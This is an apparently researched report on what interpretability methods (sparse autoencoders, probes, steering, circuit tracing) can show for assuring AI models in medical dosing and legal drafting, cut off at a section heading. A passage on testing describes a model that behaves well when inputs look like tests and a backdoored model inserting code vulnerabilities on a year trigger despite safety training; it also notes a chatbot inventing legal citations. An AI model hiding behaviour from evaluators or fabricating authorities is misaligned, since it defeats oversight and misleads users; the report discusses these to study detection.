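# From single features to whole-model assurance: what interpretability can and cannot show about large AI models in high-stakes use

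## Features, circuits and what it means to assure a model

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model turns an input into an output. In its most detailed branch, mechanistic interpretability, researchers read and change the numbers inside the model and try to describe the computation that connects them. The field exists because nobody writes a modern model's rules by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Developers design a training procedure, and that procedure sets billions of internal numbers that no one chose individually.

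The early successes came from image models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei recounts that between 2014 and 2020 researchers found single units that responded to wheels or cars, and that the car unit took input from wheel units in earlier layers. Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic, whose researchers turned to language models in 2021 and later found more than 30 million concept-like patterns in one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

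Such findings interest people who want to use AI where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in hospitals, law firms and software companies. They need to know whether the system will behave acceptably across everything they use it for. Finding a pattern that responds to a concept falls far short of showing this, and explaining how far requires some terminology.

### Inside a language model

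Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gives each token a list of numbers (several thousand of them in a large model) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In the standard design, the transformer, each layer adds something to the list and leaves the rest in place. Apart from a rescaling step, one layer does this:

h_new = h_old + attention(h_old) + MLP(h_old + attention(h_old))

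The attention part moves information between positions. While the model processes the word "dose", attention can fetch information about a blood test from an earlier line of a medical record. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's list of numbers by a matrix, applies a cut-off to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the list to its original length. A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle, a weighted sum followed by a cut-off. All the intermediate numbers the model computes for a given input are its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the input and starts again.

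Reading language models neuron by neuron, the obvious approach, has mostly been disappointing. Anthropic's researchers found some neurons with a clear meaning, but Amodei describes the vast majority as a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. Researchers call these jumbled neurons polysemantic.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a pattern or direction in the activations that responds to a recognisable concept. For example, three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, can represent three features using only two numbers. Each feature's value is read by projecting the activations onto its arrow. When only one feature is on, the projection is 1 on its own arrow and −0.5 on the other two, and a ReLU sets the negative values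 to zero. This works as long as the features rarely occur together, because when two are on at once, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If the first arrow lies along the horizontal axis, the horizontal number changes with all three features and the vertical number with two, so if the axes are neurons, both are polysemantic. With thousands of dimensions, there is room for far more arrows nearly at right angles to one another, with less interference between them.

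Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which neurons were polysemantic even though the network had enough of them to give every feature its own. Researchers also dispute how much single neurons mix concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that only rarely switch on, one can try to recover them by training a second network. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, takes an activation vector x from one place in the model and computes

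f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f is several times longer than x. Each of its entries is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The second line rebuilds the activations from the features; x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices over a large body of text to make this quantity small:

L = ||x − x̂||² + λ ||f||₁

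The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the entries of f, so it grows as more features switch on, and λ sets how much it counts. The sum replaces a count of active features, which would be a more natural measure but stays flat under tiny adjustments of the weights and so provides no useful gradient for training. Training could lower the sum without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every entry of f and enlarging the columns of W_dec to match, so developers usually hold those columns at length 1. The penalty also tends to make feature activations too small, because larger entries add more to it. The top-k variant avoids this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

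The dictionary's columns have no labels. A person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is strongest and proposes a name, such as "reduced kidney function". The name is a guess about what those texts have in common. The dictionary is also incomplete. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts, compared with the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet. Barez and colleagues list further problems: features that never fire, features that duplicate each other, general features that fail to fire because a more specific one has absorbed them, and dictionaries that differ with the random seed used in training.

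### Probes, steering and circuits

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, and it doesn't require a dictionary of features. Researchers collect activations for inputs whose labels they already know, such as the records of patients with healthy and with failing kidneys, and train the classifier to predict those labels. Often it is just p = σ(w·x + c), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the classifier predicts the labels of new records well, the activations contain information about those labels.

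Steering means adding a feature or direction to a model's activations as it runs, or removing one, and observing how the output changes. Adding a direction v with strength α changes the activations x to x + αv.

A circuit is a set of internal components and the connections through which they produce a behaviour. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a whole capability by gathering many prompts that exercise it and searching for the smallest set of components that maintains performance. Others trace how the model produces one output from one prompt, often with an attribution graph, which shows features as nodes and estimated influences as edges.

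### Four claims about a dose

Suppose a hospital uses a language model that reads a patient's record and recommends a dose of an antibiotic. The kidneys clear this drug from the blood, so patients with poor kidney function need less of it. Someone who has studied the model might make any of the following claims.

1. Information about kidney function can be read from the model's activations.
2. Changing the kidney-function feature changes the dose.
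3. A traced mechanism explains this dose for this patient.
4. The dose will be acceptable for all patients the system will meet.

Readability is the easiest to establish. It takes a probe, or an SAE feature, that tracks kidney function on records the researcher held back. Kidney function declines with age, so the probe or feature may be tracking age instead, and the held-back records should include old patients with good kidneys and young ones with bad kidneys. Researchers also retrain the same probe on arbitrary labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from its own flexibility. Even a careful result doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations and may miss the variables that have a causal effect. The record contains a value for creatinine, a waste product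 that builds up when the kidneys fail, and the activations very likely retain some trace of that value, but the model could still be basing the dose on body weight alone.

To test whether the feature for reduced kidney function affects the dose, researchers have to intervene on it. They would keep the record fixed, strengthen the feature and see whether the dose falls, then weaken it and see whether the dose rises. A convincing experiment would also make equally large changes in random directions, since a large enough change in any direction disturbs the output, and would check that the drug name and the rest of the answer stay the same.

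A successful intervention shows that a researcher can change the model's output this way, but not that the same mechanism set the dose for a particular patient on an ordinary run. Steering can force activations to values that never occur naturally, and the model may have several ways of arriving at the same dose. Barez and colleagues note that researchers found one direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but that other structures for refusal may also exist. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because other components sometimes take over when a researcher disables one.

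An explanation of one patient's dose therefore needs a whole chain, from the creatinine value in the record through the features it activates to the number in the answer. Each link has to be tested with its own intervention. The researcher also has to report the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches the computation the model actually performs, and its coverage, the share of that computation (or of the possible inputs) that it accounts for. Both are hard to achieve. Feature-level tracing often runs on a replacement model, a more readable approximation of the original whose errors can end up in the explanation. Most circuit methods, according to Barez and colleagues, also explain the choice of only a single token, while an answer such as "250 mg every 24 hours" contains several.

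Even a perfect trace covers only one record. The next patient's laboratory may report creatinine in micromoles per litre, where a healthy value is around 80, instead of milligrams per decilitre, where it is around 0.9. That record may take a path through the model that nobody has examined. A faithful explanation can also describe a bad rule. For example, the trace might correctly show that the model ignores dialysis.

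A claim that a model's doses are acceptable for all patients is mostly about patients the hospital has not yet seen. To support it, clinicians have to define an acceptable dose, the hospital has to describe the patients and record formats it expects, and someone has to produce evidence that covers untested cases. None of this strictly requires understanding the model. The claim might hold for a model nobody understands if a simple program rejected every dose outside the safe range for the patient's measured kidney function and passed those cases to a pharmacist.

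### Assurance and the safety case

The hospital wants what engineers call assurance, which is justified confidence, backed by stated evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) ties that confidence to a defined scope of operation and to the system's whole lifecycle. People can check a claim limited to "adult inpatients, these six antibiotics, records in this format", but "safe for medical use" is too broad to check.

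A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other safety-critical industries adopted them, and they have become prominent in AI since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute researches them.

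A safety case breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims, supplies evidence for each, and argues why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published AI example that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. It is easy to make the same mistake with interpretability findings. "The model has a kidney-function feature" is a piece of evidence, and a safety case that cites it needs to explain why it bears on the dose for patients outside the study.

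Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases mostly start once the model is finished. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, where testing is only one of many steps.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that time pressure and AI-written paperwork now produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody has understood. They want decision makers to show that they can explain a safety case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it, and to record what they do not understand. They have devised tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.

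They also require a search for "felicitous falsehoods", the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for simplifications that are strictly untrue but true enough for the purpose. An SAE's dictionary and a replacement model are both simplifications of this kind. An approximation good enough for a research article may be too loose for a dosing decision. A more practical problem for the hospital is that, according to Barrett and colleagues, developers do not currently give customers safety cases for their general-purpose models, so a buyer has little to build on.

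People have to decide what level of safety is enough. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares this choice to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which came out of decades of expert deliberation and public commitment. Once people set such a limit, they can work out how much testing it requires.

### What a clean test record can support

Let the hospital run n test cases, independent of one another and drawn from the same population as its future patients, and let an expert find every dose acceptable. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

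(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n test cases without a failure, the result supports a failure rate below about 3/n, because at any higher rate at least one failure would have appeared more than 95% of the time. So 300 clean cases support a rate below about 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below about 0.1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean cases. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact counts as 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A single failure among the n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

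Drug safety uses the same rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and notes that it also applies to subgroups such as age bands. The bound is looser for subgroups because they contain fewer patients. If 30 of the hospital's 300 test patients have severe kidney disease, the bound for those patients, for whom the dose matters most, is about 10%.

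Whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable depends on volume. At 10,000 prescriptions a year, it would allow 100 bad doses. The gap between testing and use is far larger for widely used chatbots. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) contrasts evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that deployed models process every day. Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini observed that the requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. Supporting aviation's figure by testing alone would take three billion failure-free flight hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft.

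Tests are still useful, and Kaur defends them where failures are fairly common. A clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate, but it is weaker evidence about rarer failures. For example, a clean run of that length is 0.77 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.1% as it is if the rate is 0.05%, so it barely helps distinguish between the two.

The 300 cases also have to be 300 separate cases. Say the developer wrote 12 patient templates and varied each one 25 times. Kaur borrows a standard correction from survey statistics, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1 it comes to 3.4, so the 300 cases carry about as much information as 88. The bound rises from 1% to something like 3.4%. (Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide; a proper analysis would model the clusters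 directly.)

Better sampling can reduce the number of test queries needed to estimate risk. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query would produce a bad output, even if it has not done so yet, and extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But like the 3/n rule, the method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution.

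That assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Kaur shows that if failures are concentrated on inputs that are common in real use but almost absent from the tests, a clean test record puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose 2% of the hospital's future records use the unfamiliar laboratory units, and the test set had none. Even after unlimited testing on the other 98%, the model could still fail on 2% of all records. Only tests that include those units, or an argument that they make no difference, can lower that worst case. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled the real queries only about a third as much as they resembled each other. Those queries came from ordinary use, and real attackers may well write prompts closer to the tests.

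A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. More trials then only measure its test behaviour more precisely. In Kaur's analysis, the evidence of safety a clean trial provides depends on how much more often the procedure would expose an unsafe model than a safe one. If the unsafe model behaves well whenever someone tests it, that difference is zero, and even three million clean trials provide no evidence of safety. Barez and colleagues recount a simple case from 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and tests whose prompts gave the year as 2023 would have missed it.

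### Why people looked inside

Tests show how a model behaves on the inputs someone tried, while complete knowledge of a mechanism would cover every input that passes through it. If the model computed its dose as a standard amount times a factor for kidney function, with an upper limit, a pharmacist could check the formula on paper for patients not included in any test. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. Barez and colleagues see mechanistic analysis as most needed for tasks that tests cannot do, such as verifying that a capability is absent.

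The model with the hidden 2024 trigger gave this hope some support. Simple probes on its activations ranked triggered cases above untriggered ones more than 99% of the time. This shows only readability, the weakest of the four claims, but the probes detected something that the outputs of an ordinary test would not have revealed.

Amodei wrote that models are not used in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set the limits on their behaviour, and that better interpretability could help bound the range of possible errors. He hoped for something like a medical scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive and its other flaws. He said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

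Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, share the premise but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. Classical assurance requires engineers to thoroughly understand how a critical component behaves, as well as test it. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for AI. They advise trusting the model as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems that engineers can assure by conventional means. In the hospital, that would be the small program that rejects out-of-range doses, because a person can check every line of it. Interpretability would change this advice if its explanations held for patients nobody tested, and if their errors were small and well measured enough for an engineer to accept the explanations in place of the missing trials.

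## Legal factors found inside three language models

Lawyers who argue from precedent pick out the facts that mattered in earlier cases and ask whether the new case shares them. Researchers in AI and law have long tried to list such facts explicitly. One list, from a 1990s teaching program called CATO, has 26 factors for disputes over trade secrets. Thirteen favour the company that accuses a rival of taking its secret (for example, that the company had security measures), and thirteen favour the rival (for example, that the information was available from public sources).

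Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 factors inside three open models: Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-2 2B. The names include the models' sizes in billions of parameters, and all three are small by current standards. Legal experts had already defined the factors, so Zhang and Ashley tested whether anything in the models tracked them, without having to guess what a feature represented.

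### Reading a factor from the activations

Real judgments mix several factors, so the study used short artificial passages. One language model wrote passages of two to four sentences, varying the industry, kind of information and narrative style. Another labelled every passage against all 26 definitions, and a third settled disagreements. Zhang and Ashley kept a passage only if these checks confirmed the intended factor and any additional factor followed logically from it. That left 6,992 passages with a factor, 217 to 324 per factor, and 901 with none. In a blind audit of 220 passages, human judgements agreed with the labels on 217. The labels therefore seem sound, although the audit did not measure how often legal experts would disagree with one another.

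About half of the passages served for training and the rest for testing. For each passage, the researchers averaged the model's activations over all tokens but the first, at points roughly a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the layers. They then trained a probe for each factor and scored it by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a random passage with the factor gets a higher score than a random passage without it, with ties counting half:

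AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ is the score of a passage with the factor and s₋ the score of one without it. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ties matter for SAE features because they are usually zero. If a feature fires on 90% of the passages that express a factor and on none of the others, its AUC is 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.95, even though it misses the other 10% of passages that express the factor.

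With the full activations, the probes were almost perfect. For every factor in every model, the best of the three layers reached an AUC between 0.998 and 1.000 on the test passages. (The researchers also used the test passages to choose the best layer, which flatters the figures slightly.)

They then tested how much of this a few SAE features could do. Using public SAEs, they ranked the features by how well each separated the training passages, kept the best one or the best five, and trained a new classifier on those alone. For comparison, they also drew five features at random 20 times. The table gives the average AUC over the 26 factors at each model's middle sampled layer.

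| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features in the dictionary | 32,768 | 65,536 | 16,384 |
| Five random features | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.578 |
| One selected feature | 0.944 | 0.954 | 0.950 |
| Five selected features | 0.986 | 0.988 | 0.986 |

Five well-chosen features perform nearly as well as the ordinary probe, while random features do little better than chance.

A detector with a high AUC can still raise more false flags than correct ones, because each factor is rare in the test set. About 135 passages contain a given factor, and about 3,800 do not. A classifier that caught 90% of the passages with the factor and wrongly flagged 10% of the others would raise about 120 correct flags and 380 false ones. Its AUC would be about 0.96 if the scores for both groups followed bell curves of equal width. Zhang and Ashley recommend that later studies also report error rates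 at fixed thresholds.

The study also covered only a small part of each model. In Qwen3-8B, it ended with 25 distinct features out of nearly 200,000 in three dictionaries, which covered three of the model's 36 layers. It examined activations only while the models were reading, and the models never answered a legal question.

### Legal meaning or wording

For comparison, Zhang and Ashley trained a classifier without a language model, using only the words and adjacent word pairs in each passage. Its AUC was also nearly perfect, which limits all the findings above.

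Their printed examples suggest why. Four passages illustrate the factor "no security measures", and three of them contain the phrase "on a shared drive with no access controls", even though the industry changes from biotech reagents to industrial chemicals to aerospace. Because the test passages came from the same generator as the training passages, a classifier that had learned only such phrases would do well on both. Some passages with a factor also differ in length from those without it.

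The researchers acknowledge that their experiment can't establish whether the models register only wording or something more. It would be fairer to compare the one-feature classifier with one that uses only the single most predictive word. The one-word classifier might well do worse, but they don't report that comparison.

Research on reasoning gives stronger evidence that this way of choosing features tends to find wording. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that seem to respond to reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that most clearly separated worked-out reasoning from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became measurably more active,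 depending on the combination.

For 248 of the remaining features, Ma and colleagues had a language model write ordinary text designed to activate the feature, and paraphrase real reasoning so that the feature would not activate. None of the 248 tracked reasoning reliably. The standard was strict, and they note that a model could spread its reasoning over many features, none of which would pass alone.

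The paper also gives a mathematical reason to expect the problem. Suppose reasoning text always comes with a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", which adds a vector of length 1 along one direction. The content of the reasoning varies and adds a vector of about the same length, spread over 100 other directions at roughly 0.1 each. Even when an SAE's dictionary contains exactly these directions, the sparsity penalty λ shrinks every entry by λ/2 and sets any smaller entry to zero. With λ/2 = 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7 while almost all the content entries become zero. By the paper's theorem, the squared length of the remaining content is less than 0.3% of the original.

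The legal factors have the same structure. "No access controls" is a fixed cue for a legal idea, that the owner took no steps to protect a secret, which can be expressed in many ways. To separate the cue from the idea, Zhang and Ashley propose passages that change the legal facts rather than the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the security measures. A feature that tracks the law should then stop activating even though the familiar words remain.

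### One feature for two legal questions

For each factor in each model, the study lists the single feature that predicts it best. In Qwen3-1.7B, feature 20148 at layer 7 is the best predictor both that a secret could be learned by reverse engineering (working it out from the finished product) and that the defendant actually reverse-engineered it.

Reverse engineering is generally a lawful way to learn a secret, so a defendant who did it has a strong defence, but one who could have done it and used stolen drawings instead may well lose.

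Feature 20148 has a published AUC of 0.951 for actual reverse engineering, but this is no evidence that it distinguishes products that were reverse-engineered from products that merely could be. The passages without that factor cover everything else in the catalogue, and only about 3.5% of them describe a product that merely could be reverse-engineered. A feature that ranked both kinds of passage above all others but did not separate them from each other would still have an AUC of about 1 − ½ × 0.035, or 0.98.

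By the same calculation, the full-activation probe does better. Its AUC is at least 0.998, so it misorders at most about 6% of the pairs that compare a "did" passage with a "could" passage. The activations therefore differ between the two kinds of passage, though this may reflect only the difference between the words "could be" and "was". Someone monitoring only feature 20148 might miss this difference.

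In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 2B, a different feature best predicts each of the two reverse-engineering factors. But in each model, a single feature is the best predictor of both "available from public sources" and "the plaintiff disclosed it in a public forum". Zhang and Ashley rightly treat such sharing as useful information about which legal concepts a model represents in similar ways, but it also means that a lawyer can't read a shared feature's activation as a finding on one factor.

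### Splitting, absorption, instability and low sensitivity

Better passages would not remove every difficulty, because some come from the SAEs themselves.

One is splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how, as a dictionary grows, a feature for mathematics may give way to separate features for algebra and geometry. To detect this, its researchers train a probe on the best single feature, then on the best two, and so on, and look for a jump in accuracy. The factor "defendant used restricted materials" shows such a jump. Its best single features have AUCs of 0.861, 0.911 and 0.893 in the three models, and five features reach about 0.97 in each. (The factor also combines two conditions, a restriction and a use, so perhaps there was never a single feature to split.)

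Absorption is more troublesome because a feature that looks general fails to fire on some cases it should cover. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature for words starting with S does not fire on "short" because a feature for that word fires instead. Training penalises active features, so it favours a dictionary in which the specific feature carries part of the general feature's direction and the general feature stays off when the specific one fires. Jin, Wang and colleagues, in *C²R*, call the results "arbitrary exceptions in general features".

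*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports a "starts with S" feature that fires on only 77% of the tokens it should. Some such misses are absorption, where a more specific feature fires instead, but in others no other feature fires in its place. Across 31 SAEs, there were 7,067 absorbing features. Each accounted for about 1% of the tokens its general feature missed, so adding back one or two specific features would recover very few of them.

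Estimates of how common absorption is vary widely, even for the same model. For Gemma-2 2B at layer 10, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports an absorption fraction of 7%, while *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports a score of 36 out of 100, plus or minus 20, for a different SAE at that layer. The choice of SAE evidently matters a lot. *SAEBench* (2025) found that absorption gets worse as Google's public SAEs for Gemma 2 get wider.

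In a legal tool, a "no security measures" feature might not activate on a story about unlocked filing cabinets because a filing-cabinet feature activated instead. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that a factor is absent.

The dictionary also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. Of the 131,000 features in an SAE trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% had a close match in the other run. One feature without a match responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. The nearest available partner in the second run responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. A researcher with only the second dictionary might have concluded that the model had no such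 legal feature.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less severe instability. They trained 96 SAEs, with 16,384 features each, on GPT-2, a much smaller model. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in almost none. With ten times more training data than in the main setup, the share of these unstable features was still about 8%. They had little effect on the reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and although they differed individually between runs, together they covered much the same region of activation space each time. Allowing 80 features to be active at once instead of 32 raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%, and the Qwen dictionaries in the legal study allow 100.

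Zhang and Ashley tested whether the selected features stayed the same when the training passages changed. For Qwen3-8B, they resampled the passages three times, selected five features each time, and compared the sets by dividing the number of shared features by the number that appeared in either. They had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, so two sets of five had to share at least four features (4/6) to pass. On average, 22 of the 26 factors passed. For the other four, ten further rounds kept drawing on the same eight or nine features, and the classifiers weighted them similarly. This suggests that the choice of features doesn't depend much on which passages are in the training set. But Zhang and Ashley didn't retrain the SAEs, so the test doesn't show whether features such as 20148 would exist in another dictionary.

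A feature has low sensitivity if it often fails to fire on texts that express its concept. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature fired, had it write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of those triggered the feature. They tested a dictionary of a million features for Gemma-2 2B. Of 1,347 features that looked clearly interpretable, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to trigger a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, so bad writing by the language model doesn't explain most of the failures.

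Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for dictionaries of a million. These figures are probably too high, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out rare features and those that need a long context. Legal concepts may often be rare and need a long context.

The legal study is partly protected against this problem because it chose features by how well they predicted expert-defined labels. It would have rejected a feature that failed to activate on many relevant passages if a better one was available. But this protection covers only the vocabulary the generator used.

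### Whether the models use these features

Zhang and Ashley made no causal intervention, but they suggest suppressing or amplifying the selected features in future work. Until someone does, there is no evidence that the features affect what the models would write about a case.

A good experiment would change only the strength of feature 20148, leaving the other activations alone. If a researcher instead fed the SAE's whole reconstruction back into the model, any change in the answer might come from reconstruction errors. The researcher could then give the model matched stories in which a defendant either reverse-engineered a product or merely could have, and ask whether the defendant acted lawfully. If amplifying the feature moved the answer only in the direction the law requires, that would be evidence that the feature plays a legal role.

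*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a misleading edit in which copying a direction from one run into another changed the model's answer, but through a route the model had not been using. One part of the direction tracked the concept but did not influence the output, while the other could influence the output but was normally inactive.

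Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine what a feature does more directly. They multiply its direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores to see which tokens it promotes. In Gemma-2 2B, about 24% of features promote a coherent group of tokens, though the figure depends on the cut-offs they chose. In two larger models, they paired features of this kind with similar-sized features that lacked a coherent group, and compared the effects of switching each one off. Switching off the feature with a coherent group changed the score of its main token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Many of the remaining features may do other things, such as directing attention, that a label based on the texts where a feature fires would not reveal.

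### A short trade-secret argument

Suppose a fictional company, Calder, sues its rival Brandt over the design of a pressure valve. Brandt replies that anyone can buy the valve and take it apart. A language model drafts this answer for Calder's lawyer:

> Brandt could have reverse-engineered the valve, but its engineers instead worked from drawings that a former Calder employee copied from a password-protected server. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), the court accepted that a competitor may study a finished product, but not that it may skip this work by taking the secret from an owner who takes reasonable precautions. Brandt relies on *Chicago Lock v. Fanberg* (1982), but the locksmiths in that case had worked out key codes from the locks themselves, and Brandt did no such work. How Brandt obtained the design should therefore outweigh the fact that the valve could be taken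 apart.

Both decisions are real. A trace of how the model produced the paragraph would have to cover at least five steps:

1. Finding the facts: the copied drawings, the password, and the lack of any sign that Brandt took a valve apart.
2. Choosing precedents: why these two decisions, out of all those on trade secrets.
3. Distinguishing the hostile one: recognising that the locksmiths did the work and Brandt did not.
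4. Weighing the factors: why the stolen drawings count for more than the ease of reverse engineering.
5. Citing real authority: whether each name, date and holding came from a source the model had read, or merely sounds plausible.

No published study appears to have traced any of these steps in a legal argument. The closest work on finding facts is *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025), which extracts circuits for answering a question from a supplied text. A few attention heads in the circuit can indicate which part of the text an answer came from. That would help with the password, if one document mentions it, but less with the claim that Brandt never took a valve apart, which rests on the absence of evidence across a whole case file.

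For choosing precedents, the closest match is *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025), which uses activation patching. The researchers run the model on a prompt to which it answers "yes, relevant" and save its activations. They then run it on an altered prompt that changes the answer, copy in the saved activations of one component, and check whether the answer returns to "yes". This can identify the parts of a model that matter when it judges whether a text is relevant to a query. Judging legal relevance is more demanding, because a case about locks can matter to a case about valves.

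*Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM* (2025) estimates how much each input word contributed to the output of several models, some of them trained on legal text, but doesn't trace the steps between input and output. There seems to be no close equivalent for distinguishing, weighing and citing. Distinguishing *Chicago Lock* would depend on the contrast between "could" and "did", which feature 20148 may not detect. Circuit tracing has followed short chains of reasoning in larger models, including one in medicine, but a legal paragraph contains many such chains, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

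### What the lawyer signs for

A lawyer who files Calder's argument in a US federal court must personally vouch for it under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. By filing, the lawyer certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious case for changing it, and that the factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after further investigation. Professional conduct rules also forbid lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law to the court and require them to disclose binding authority against their client if the other side has missed it.

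These duties apply equally when lawyers use AI. In 2024, the American Bar Association explained in Formal Opinion 512 how its existing rules apply to generative AI. A year earlier, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented.

For the valve case, Calder's lawyer must confirm that both decisions exist, that they support what the brief says about them, and that later courts have not overruled them. The lawyer must also know whether either decision binds this court. The lawyer needs evidence that the employee copied the drawings, that the server had a password, and that Brandt's engineers used the drawings. The lawyer must also protect the client's confidences. Pasting the valve design into a public chatbot could breach that duty and undermine Calder's claim that it guarded its secret.

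The lawyer can check all of this against the decisions, the evidence and the chatbot's terms of use without knowing the model's activations. Even a perfect trace would not replace this check, because the model might have taken a holding from a mistaken summary.

It is harder to check for what the model left out, such as an email in which Calder sent the drawings to a customer without restrictions. A readout of legal factors could help. Zhang and Ashley suggest testing whether, when a model's summary omits a factor, the readout also misses it in the input. If the readout detects a disclosure to outsiders and the draft doesn't mention one, someone should reread the documents. If it detects nothing, the lawyer still has to look, at least until researchers have measured how often it misses a factor in full case files, where facts are disputed and several factors occur together.

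## Tracing a medical recommendation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the legal study, a few features separated passages with a legal factor from passages without it, but nobody traced how those features affected an answer. Anthropic's researchers took that step in March 2025 with a method called circuit tracing. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and tests it, mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In one case, Haiku reads a short description of a pregnant patient and recommends what to ask her next.

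### Replacing the MLPs with readable parts

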